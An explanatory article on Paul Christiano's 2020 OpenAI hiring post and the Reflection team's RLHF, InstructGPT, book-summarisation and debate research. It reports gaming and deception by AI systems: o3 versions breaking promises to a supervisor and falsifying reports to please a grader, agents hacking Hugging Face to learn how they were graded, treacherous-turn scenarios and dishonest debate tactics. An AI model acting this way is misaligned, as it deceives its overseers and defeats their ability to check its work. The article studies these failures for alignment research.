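# Paul Christiano's 2020 post recruiting engineers and researchers to align GPT-3 at OpenAI

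## What the post said, and whom it wanted to hire

*Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* is a job advertisement that Paul Christiano published in October 2020, when he led a small research team at OpenAI, the company that built the language model GPT-3. The team, known as Reflection, worked on alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its users or developers want. Christiano wanted to hire machine learning engineers and researchers. He also argued in the post that the work would directly reduce existential risk from AI, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparable loss.

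The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, and on two related sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative interface for LessWrong, lists it under Christiano's username, dated 1 October 2020. Readers there gave it 206 points, the second-highest score among posts listed for that week.

### GPT-3 and the API

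A language model estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. To write a paragraph, it picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, by having the model predict the next word and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right word more probable. The model could then answer questions, translate and write passable essays, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks.

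A system of this kind can predict text very well and still be a poor assistant. Suppose someone types that their knee hurts on the stairs and asks what to do. On the internet, the next words might be a doctor's careful answer, another person's complaint about their own knee, a useless remedy or an advertisement for a brace. An accurate predictor gives each of these some probability, and nothing in its training favours the one that would help the person most. Ajeya Cotra also used health advice as an example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), writing that GPT-3 seemed to contain more medical knowledge than a user could readily get out of it. In 2020 users mostly coped by prompting, which meant rewording their input until the most likely continuation happened to be the useful one.

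OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface). A developer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation, so a business could build a product on GPT-3 without having its own copy. Christiano wrote that the model's misalignment therefore mattered to OpenAI's "bottom line", and that an API trying to help its user would be much better than one trying to predict internet text.

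Christiano later told Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, that an AI is aligned when it is trying to do what you want it to do. The word "trying" is central to this definition, which concerns the system's aim, so a weak model could be aligned and still get things wrong.

Reflection's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

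A commenter called jbash doubted that anyone could define "helping" well enough to build it into a machine, and would rather have bought the best available text predictor than one muddied with OpenAI's idea of helpfulness. The reply was that the word is indeed hard to define, but that imitating a person who is trying to help is still better than imitating a person who is writing an internet article, and that only a minority of API applications needed predictions of internet text. RLHF partly answers the first complaint, since a judge can often recognise the better of two answers without a definition. It does less to address the second, because somebody at OpenAI still picks the judges and writes their instructions.

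### The Reflection team

By his own later account, Christiano had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015 and began working on it when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He had just finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. At first he considered testing the idea with synthetic feedback, where a program stands in for the human judge. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. That meant finding people to make the judgments and organising their work.

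In mid-2017 Christiano also tried a prototype on language models with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and was more convinced that language models were the most important place to study the problem. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge find the better answer. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019, after building a lot of infrastructure for working with language models because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

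Irving later left for the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session held in spring 2021, Christiano said he had always expected to return to theoretical work and would probably have done so sooner if Irving's departure had not left him in charge. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, about three months after publishing the advertisement, and Jan Leike took over. In the same session, Christiano said he had stayed as long as he did largely to get this kind of alignment effort going. He still thought OpenAI was a good place for people excited about that work, though he warned that he now knew less about the company.

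### The jobs

Reflection had seven members when the post appeared. A reply in the comments, written in the team's name, gave the number of openings as one or two over the coming months.

Christiano wrote that the team was devoting about 20% of its effort to applying basic alignment methods to the API. Another 60% went into extending existing methods to tasks too hard for people to evaluate, particularly summarising texts longer than a human trainer has time to read. The remaining 20% went into conceptual research on areas that nobody knew how to supervise, and into experiments on debates between humans. He expected successful ideas to move from concept to prototype to product, and he saw all this work as practice for when OpenAI or another organisation deployed AI powerful enough to transform society.

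He then listed five core tasks, and noted that most members of the team did only some of them:

- Build and maintain the code for trying out new ways of training large language models. It had to accommodate changes that nobody could foresee and still serve as a solid base for 6 to 12 months.
- Oversee training runs: judge how well a model is learning, work out why it is learning badly, and make changes. This included preparing datasets, managing computing resources and tuning hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training begins.
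- Design and conduct experiments on the models and the training methods.
- Build and maintain the code for delegating work to about 70 people who provided input to training.
- Take part in discussions about what the team should work on.

On the Reflection team, one to three people maintained most pieces of code, and two to four teammates used them. An engineer there would have known every user of their software personally and heard quickly when it broke.

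The delegation system best illustrates the day-to-day work. Christiano described a typical workflow in four steps. He did not name the skills each step required, but they are fairly clear from the steps.

First, the software samples text from books. Somebody has to write code that cleans the text, cuts it at sensible points and records who received each passage. This is ordinary data processing, but an error here affects every later step.

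The system next collects several workers' answers to questions about the passage. This requires a web interface, a job queue and a database that can handle workers closing the browser halfway through. It also requires someone who can write questions that all the workers will interpret the same way. Asking several workers costs more than asking one, but it shows the team where careful readers disagree, which can mean that the question was bad.

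Then a language model runs on the answers. This step requires skills that web development alone would not teach an engineer: knowing how the model takes its input and how much text it can handle at once, and deciding what should happen when it returns something empty or garbled.

Finally, the software shows the results to a different person, who evaluates them. If the team wants to train on these evaluations, the code has to store them in a form that a training run can read, and the instructions have to get evaluators to apply roughly the same standard, so the engineer's job is partly designing experiments.

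Christiano also wanted the system to monitor how fast and how well people worked and to assign tasks automatically. No researcher can read everything 70 workers produce, so spotting the careless ones requires statistics. Because the research kept changing, the team had to be able to add new kinds of tasks without rebuilding the rest of the system.

A good general software engineer could have done much of this, but overseeing training takes more specific experience. When a model learns badly, there is rarely an error message, and the cause may be the data, a hyperparameter or a bug that doesn't stop the program. People mostly learn to tell these causes apart by training models.

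### What applicants needed

The post did not list any required qualifications, such as a degree, publications, years of experience or a background in alignment. The closest Christiano came to a criterion was his remark that the team was short of "excellent researchers and engineers who are excited to work on alignment". Being excited to work on alignment is a much lower bar than having already done so, though "excellent" is a high bar, and he did not define it. The post linked to a separate application page for each role, and those pages may have set further conditions.

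Christiano did not promise that engineers new to alignment could contribute at once, and he gave no estimate of how long they would need. In the comments, one reader asked whether the engineering job would suit strong engineers and mathematicians with no background in machine learning. The answer, again in the team's name, was that such a background was "very helpful". Strong engineers who wanted to learn machine learning could apply too, but with "no promises" about how well the team would handle their applications in that round. A lack of machine learning experience could therefore count against an applicant, but the exchange did not mention alignment experience.

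Another reader asked for the quickest way to reach the skill level OpenAI expected, and received a link to a podcast episode on machine learning engineering and safety. In the 2021 question session, Christiano said he had found it useful to spend three to six months learning machine learning on his own, and would probably recommend the same to others. This was general advice for junior alignment researchers, not the entry standard for Reflection. Other replies under the post said that the team expected to require work from the office again at some point in 2021, which ruled out a permanently remote job. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had sponsored American work visas before.

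The post's tone is odd given that the team had only one or two places to fill. Christiano addressed engineers and researchers at large, and wrote that the team had the money to hire more people and lacked only the right candidates. One or two hires would still expand the team of seven by 14% to 29% within months, which is a lot for a group in which one to three people maintained most pieces of code.

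The reply that gave the number of openings was also optimistic that Reflection and similar efforts would keep growing, and that over the long term a lot of people could be working on these problems. The post was "definitely written with that in mind", in the hope that readers' enthusiasm would lead to more than the current round of hires. How fast the team grew would depend partly on how strong the candidates were. On this account, the post was also meant to interest people early enough that they could prepare for openings that did not yet exist. That would explain why so much of it is argument and description, and why it is so vague about qualifications. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a 2021 appeal by an employee of the AI company Anthropic, was more direct. It told anyone who could write a substantial contribution to a major machine learning library that safety labs wanted to interview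 them that day.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the site did not allow job advertisements. The lead moderator replied that occasional ones were welcome, especially when they prompted discussion of an organisation's work.

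## The argument that aligning GPT-3 was real alignment work

Christiano could have presented the jobs as good experience for people who hoped to work on dangerous AI later. He claimed more than that: if the research succeeded, it would itself reduce existential risk. The argument in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* has four premises:

1. GPT-3 is similar enough to prosaic AGI that researchers can work on key alignment problems without conjecture or speculative analogies.
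2. The work is "the real thing" and not a warm-up problem.
3. Misalignment costs OpenAI money, so the people who deploy the models will care whether the research succeeds.
4. Carrying ideas all the way to a production system builds skills that the field needs and shows whether the ideas work.

Prosaic AGI is Christiano's term for human-level or stronger AI that developers build by scaling up known machine learning methods, with no new insight into intelligence.

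Someone could accept some of these premises and reject others. A model may share its design and training with a future dangerous system but still be too weak to show the failures that matter most. Companies may also adopt a technique because it is worth a lot of money, even if it doesn't solve the problem that worries people.

### How closely GPT-3 resembled dangerous AI

Many earlier alignment experiments took place in gridworlds, simple games in which a simulated agent moves around a board. A researcher can build one where the agent gets more reward by tampering with its reward signal than by doing its task, but the lesson applies to a system that writes essays only by analogy. GPT-3 already wrote essays, so researchers could study such a system directly.

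Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the fullest case for this kind of research in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She calls a model narrowly superhuman if it has the potential to outdo some group of people at a particular task. In her health example, GPT-3 may have learned more about illness than the people rating its advice knew. Those people would need a way to train it to give the best advice it could, and a way to tell whether they had succeeded. Supervisors of an AI more capable than humans at everything would face the same problem in every field. Cotra considered AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, a worse test case because winning or losing already gives the training process a precise score.

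She proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Expert programmers might first train a model to write short functions. People who cannot program would then try to get equally good code from it, perhaps by having other models explain the code or by splitting the judgment into smaller questions. Researchers could compare the results with the experts' version to see how close the non-programmers came. They could therefore test a method for supervising a more knowledgeable system while somebody still knows the right answer.

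Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on a draft of Cotra's post in March 2021. He is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He agreed that GPT-3 posed a genuine problem, because it contained medical knowledge and nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He expected everyone to die if people understood a superhuman AI as poorly as they understood GPT-3. But he had more hope for research that examined the inside of the model than for research that only trained it further, including with human feedback.

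Yudkowsky also warned that a sandwiching experiment might succeed only because of conditions that later stop holding. For instance, the AI might be too weak to model human psychology in detail, or the researchers might have optimised it only lightly. A stronger AI could also change the world so much that it no longer resembled the one the AI was trained in.

The resemblance was weakest for the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while its developers can still correct it, then acts against them once they can't. GPT-3 showed no sign of planning such a turn. Cotra called this a weakness of her proposed projects, but she thought milder treachery would probably appear first, and that people used to working with large models would have a decent chance of learning from it. She also expected a significant part of AI risk to come from more mundane failures. In 2021 the milder treachery was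 still a prediction, so GPT-3 could support Christiano's premise much better for the problem of supervising a knowledgeable model than for the problem of deception.

### Whether it was "the real thing"

Christiano's post quoted Yudkowsky, who had called the team's latest results, on training models to summarise text from human feedback, "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". In the comments, Christiano added that Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed" and had not endorsed its overall plan. Christiano understood Yudkowsky's objection to be that the team was moving the most important difficulties into the part of the plan that was still vague and speculative.

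RLHF fails where human judges can't tell good outputs from bad ones. The team's main line of work was to help the judges with other AI systems, which works only if someone can establish that those systems are trustworthy too. Christiano thought the approach might yet work, and looked forward to either convincing MIRI that prosaic AI could be aligned or being convinced that it couldn't. MIRI remains unconvinced. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, wrote that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

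Christiano denied that aligning GPT-3 was a warm-up, yet he also described the team's work as practice for putting alignment into transformative AI. These claims are in some tension, but they are consistent if he meant that the methods would carry over and that the team was practicing how to deploy them. Cotra put more emphasis on practice. She wrote that aligning narrowly superhuman models could reduce risk by building know-how and tools, by giving people more helpful AI assistants before superintelligence arrives, and by testing or discovering a long-term solution. Her case is easier to defend than his because the first two benefits don't require today's method to be the final one.

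Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, doubted how much of the work would be about alignment. He thought getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, and he would have preferred researchers to try to make it answer truthfully. Cotra replied that she valued usefulness mainly as a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem. She worried that a push for honesty would lead researchers to work on errors that people could easily notice themselves. Hubinger found this fairly persuasive, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering. Both liked the team's summarisation research because it used one task to study a general method rather than to build a finished product.

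In 2023 Christiano gave a more qualified defence of his RLHF work. He had expected since 2015 that simple versions of RLHF would have problems, because it is hard to evaluate the consequences of an action and because a treacherous turn could do damage before anyone reacted. He agreed that most of the claimed benefits would disappear if the whole approach was impractical.

Christiano thought the case that RLHF would fail fatally was incomplete. Most of the arguments applied only above human level, and nobody could say how far above. AI might transform society, including alignment research, before the failures became fatal. Arguments that a model would learn to deceive its trainers could make earlier fatal failures plausible, but he thought they supported a probability nearer 50% than 90%. People might also find fundamental improvements to RLHF. On this view, aligning GPT-3 was a first component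 of a plan for moderately superhuman AI, and might not be enough for much stronger systems. The advertisement's phrase "the real thing" does not convey that limit.

### Evidence from the models of 2026

Newer models have made one of the disputed failures easier to study. A model rewarded for satisfying a grader might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart, using versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

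The researchers wrote thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

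A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether models would side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law when the two conflicted on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training progressed, though the rise was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply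 become more obedient to anything they read.

The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-3 resembled prosaic AGI. RLHF and o3's training both reward a language model for scoring well, so the team was working with the right general kind of training. But o3's training run focused on capabilities, whereas RLHF rewards what people prefer. Reward-seeking also requires a model to represent its grader and act on beliefs about it, and GPT-3 was probably too weak for researchers to have found much of this in 2020.

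Reward-seeking bears more directly on whether aligning GPT-3 was "the real thing". Christiano defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, and a reward-seeker can score very well while trying to do something else. Training against its bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader checks. This confirms that learning from evaluations involves a real alignment problem and suggests that more of the same training may not solve it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra wrote that it was hard to tell whether companies had simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. The concern extends beyond laboratory tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan described hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

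One might answer that AI has become much more capable since 2020 without causing a catastrophe, so alignment training must be working. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* made a detailed safety case for its models, including the claims that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

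Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If they are right, Christiano's claim about existential risk remains largely untested. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whether or not anyone has aligned it, so its good record is little evidence of what alignment training will do for a stronger one. If even the models of 2026 were safe mainly because they lacked capability, GPT-3, a far weaker model from 2020, could not have tested alignment under the conditions that matter most, when a model could cause a catastrophe. Hubinger,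 who had since moved to Anthropic, expressed a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), where he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones.

### Whether commercial value was an advantage

Christiano's commercial premise depended on customers wanting a model that tried to help them, which jbash had doubted. Replying in the comments, Christiano granted that the advantage of imitating a helpful person was "not completely obvious". Another reader conceded that "helpful" software, such as Microsoft's Clippy, was often irritating, but said Christiano was trying to solve the hard problem of defining helpfulness.

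OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which largely settled the question of whether customers wanted an assistant. A company had now put an alignment method into a major product, but this success also strengthened the objection that RLHF was making AI more profitable and so bringing dangerous AI closer.

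Cotra had considered that objection in 2021. She estimated that the world was spending about a hundred times as much on AI as on the kind of alignment work she proposed. A dollar spent on that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of investment in advancing AI to increase both by the same proportion. She thought this unlikely but possible, and worried more about exciting demonstrations than about written arguments. She also said the research would differ from ordinary product development because researchers would keep the model the same size, seek out difficult tasks and favour methods that worked across many fields.

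Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pressed the objection in a public exchange with Christiano in 2023. He argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. Half would be $5 billion, which would exceed Cotra's hundredfold threshold unless the RLHF work had cost more than $50 million. However, Habryka counted AI investment much more broadly than Cotra had.

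Christiano replied that ChatGPT's impact came more from its conversational format, its ease of use and the public's failure to notice how good language models had become. He thought that training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier safety work. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and he wanted to see RLHF at a company that Christiano's circle had not influenced.

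About a month later, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and seemed to have been developed without RLHF. He took it as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. Another commenter blamed poor training, noting that other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing's did. Nobody in the exchange had a controlled comparison of two chatbots that differed only in the use of RLHF, which they would have needed to answer the question.

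Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing about the money once Habryka explained that he meant total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was then willing to accept that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5%. He estimated that cancelling its release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the acceleration was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was more directly aimed at general AI and there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano later made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up powerful AI by a few days.

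He also argued in 2023 that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue, since imitation and cruder fixes worked nearly as well. This is in tension with the advertisement, which made the link to OpenAI's revenue a selling point. Misalignment can be expensive even when RLHF is only one of several ways to reduce it, but then commercial pressure gives a company a reason to use the cheapest fix, whether or not it will still work on a more dangerous model.

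If other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team did little to speed up dangerous AI, but it also did less for safety, since its main contribution was to make the method available earlier. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that, without him, a comparable paper on human feedback would have taken another year or so. Christiano thought the head start was valuable because researchers could begin sooner on the problems that RLHF leaves unsolved. He also thought that holding back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

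### Building as a way to learn

The premise about skills and feedback is the easiest to defend, because it can hold even if RLHF eventually fails. Christiano says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if someone did. Many of the more ambitious proposals, including debate between AI systems, also require a model to learn from expensive judgments. Someone had to get RLHF working before anyone could try these more complicated methods.

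Christiano connected this to his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano wrote in 2023 that some of those plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges. In his experience, engineers could build complicated things in small steps, learning from each attempt. He warned that if a field avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether, it would have predictable and potentially huge difficulties when it finally had to implement something.

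People who would struggle with alignment theory could also do this work. Cotra thought a strong software engineer could retrain in machine learning over 6 to 12 months and start contributing, with a lead researcher choosing the problems. This division of labour matters because a reward-seeking model would pass most of the same tests as an aligned one, so an engineer can get plenty of feedback on whether a product works without learning whether it is aligned.

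Christiano made a similar distinction in 2023, writing that improving RLHF was not automatically alignment research, or even good on balance, and that each project needed an argument for how it addressed an important failure. He was particularly interested in training models to give correct answers where human judges can't easily check them, and in cases where a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users.

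## What the team's three lines of work produced

When Christiano posted the advertisement, his team, Reflection, had already used its method to train small versions of GPT-3 to write summaries that people often preferred to ones a human had written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported this result, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper. The post's three lines of work took up questions the paper had left open: whether the method would work for OpenAI's customers, whether it could cover texts too long for a judge to read, and what to do when judges could not evaluate an answer at all.

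### Learning to summarise

People who write long posts on the discussion site Reddit often add a summary of a sentence or two. The team collected 123,169 of these posts and first trained its models to imitate the summaries. But this kind of training can penalize a model as much for using a synonym as for inventing a fact, and it teaches the model to copy the bad summaries along with the good ones.

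The team paid workers, known as labelers, to read a post and two summaries of it and pick the better summary. Each summary could come from the current model, an earlier model or the person who wrote the post. The finished dataset held 64,832 comparisons.

The team then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. Write x for the post, y⁺ for the summary the labeler chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected. The reward model r gives each summary a score, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

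loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

E stands for the average over all comparisons, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen summary scores one point more than the rejected one, σ gives 0.73, so the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the labeler's choice and the loss is 0.31. If the chosen summary scores one point less, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the team got a numerical scale of quality without asking anyone to score a summary.

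Finally, the language model wrote summaries, received scores and adjusted itself to score higher. Its full reward was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to summary y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The researchers choose β, which sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from the original. If training has made a summary ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3 and the model loses 2.3β points. This penalty discourages the model from writing the same few things every time, and from writing text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

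Labelers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%. Some of this advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although their summarisation training had covered only Reddit.

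The more worrying finding came from an experiment that varied β, letting some models drift much further than others to get a high score. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training the reward model's scores kept rising while labelers liked the results less, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. A post about a broken fridge became a garbled complaint that the landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair, ending in "pls halp". The summaries of posts about gymnastics and a roommate's rent used much the same words, though the gist was usually still there.

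The reward model had learned from a limited set of fairly ordinary summaries, so its scores meant little for text this strange. The penalty reduces the problem by keeping the model close to the one it started from, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and someone still has to ask people to judge when to stop optimizing. That was easy with Reddit posts because anyone could see that the summaries had gone wrong, but it would be much harder on a task where people can't tell.

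Using human feedback also took a lot of time and computing power. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and training the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one GPU, the type of chip used for this work. Later researchers found more efficient ways to use human feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes training a model on only 100 written comments to produce summaries about as good as human ones.

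### From summaries to InstructGPT

Applying these methods to the API took up about a fifth of Reflection's effort in 2020. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which later moved to a separate team. It led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The method was almost the same as before, but the tasks were far more varied. Customers had asked for stories, ideas, rewrites and answers to questions. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons, so this produced data much faster than showing people two responses at a time.

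Labelers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the full-size GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples, so the prompt rewording that users relied on in 2020 closed only part of the gap.

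The results did not change much when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The original test might have been unfair, since customers had written most of its prompts for earlier instruction-following models. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. The final training of the 175-billion-parameter model took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, so pleasing customers this way took far less computing than building a larger model would.

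InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3 in some respects. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though labelers preferred its answers to those of the full-size GPT-3.

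Other faults came from the feedback itself. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions, probably because the instructions told labelers to reward humility. It usually did what users asked even when this was harmful, and when asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. This is roughly what one would expect, since the researchers had put helpfulness to the user first during training.

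Of the three lines of work, the one by Ouyang and colleagues came closest to what Christiano had advertised, a method that went from an idea to a product. Christiano defined alignment by what a model is trying to do, and the work provides less evidence about that. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see the model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

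Training on preferences has since become routine. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how developers commonly train current models on feedback from people or other AI systems. Neither source is fully reliable. Human labels are also expensive, and models can learn to exploit an automated judge's weaknesses.

### Summarising books

In 2020, Reflection put most of its effort into tasks that a person can't easily judge. Someone judging a summary of a Reddit post can read the post in a minute, but someone judging a summary of a novel would have to read the whole novel. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) avoided this by splitting the job into pieces.

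If each summary is a tenth as long as its source, a 100,000-word book can be summarised in 111 tasks. Software cuts the book into 100 passages of 1,000 words, and the model summarises each in 100 words. The software then divides the resulting 10,000 words into ten groups of 1,000, and the model summarises each group in 100 words. Finally, the model condenses those ten summaries into a 100-word summary of the book. A person checking any one of these tasks has to read only about 1,000 words.

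The real system worked much like this, except that each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten and the model also saw earlier summaries for context. The same model handled every level. Labelers wrote and compared summaries of single pieces of text, and the team trained GPT-3 on their choices, as it had with the Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues estimated that each data point would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read entire books.

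To evaluate the final summaries, the team picked 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen, and had two labelers read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. Its average rating was well below that of the human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

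One reason is that a judge checked each summary only against the text directly below it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance. Working from only a short passage, the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. A judge with the same passage could easily miss the error, and a judge one level up would see only a summary that mentions a proposal. Some of what matters in a novel is also lost when each part is summarized separately. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment that builds slowly may never be important enough in any one chapter to be included in the summary.

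More training on the upper levels did not help. Models trained only on the first small branch of the tree did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues thought that errors building up from level to level were part of the problem. Their experiment showed that people could train a model on a task too long for them to judge directly, but it did not show that checking every piece guarantees that the whole is good.

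Models that can take in a whole novel at once have made this method less necessary for summaries. The difficulty now lies with AI agents, which can carry out long tasks faster than anyone can review them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews two methods related to the one used for books. Recursive reward modelling uses a hierarchy of learned evaluators, with human judgment at its base, to assess work that people can't assess unaided. Process reward models score each step of a model's reasoning, and have done best in mathematics and programming, where steps can often be checked. Much of what agents do can't be checked in this way, and according to the review, it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use.

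### Debates between people

The remaining fifth of the team's work included experiments on debate. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), AI debaters take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The hope was that the honest debater could show the judge the weak point in the other's case, so the judge would not have to check all of it.

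A mathematical result supported the debate approach. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time. But this assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team tested the idea in the second half of 2019 with people in both roles. The debaters argued about physics questions that have clear answers but confuse most people. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words, choosing the meaning later. The researchers responded with stricter rules. One of them, cross-examination, would save a copy of an AI debater whenever it made a claim. Its opponent could later question the copy, which could not tell which meaning had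 become convenient because it would not know what had happened in the debate since.

The stricter rules did not stop a tactic that *Debate update* called the obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrated it with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of two primes that nobody had published. A dishonest debater can deny that it has prime factors by picking some number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest opponent can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to fool a judge, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

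If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. If neither debater knows where it is, the honest one can only insist that the argument contains one, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their original hope had been "overly optimistic". With realistic debaters, a judge could trust only conclusions that a debater had enough computing power to verify, a much smaller set than PSPACE.

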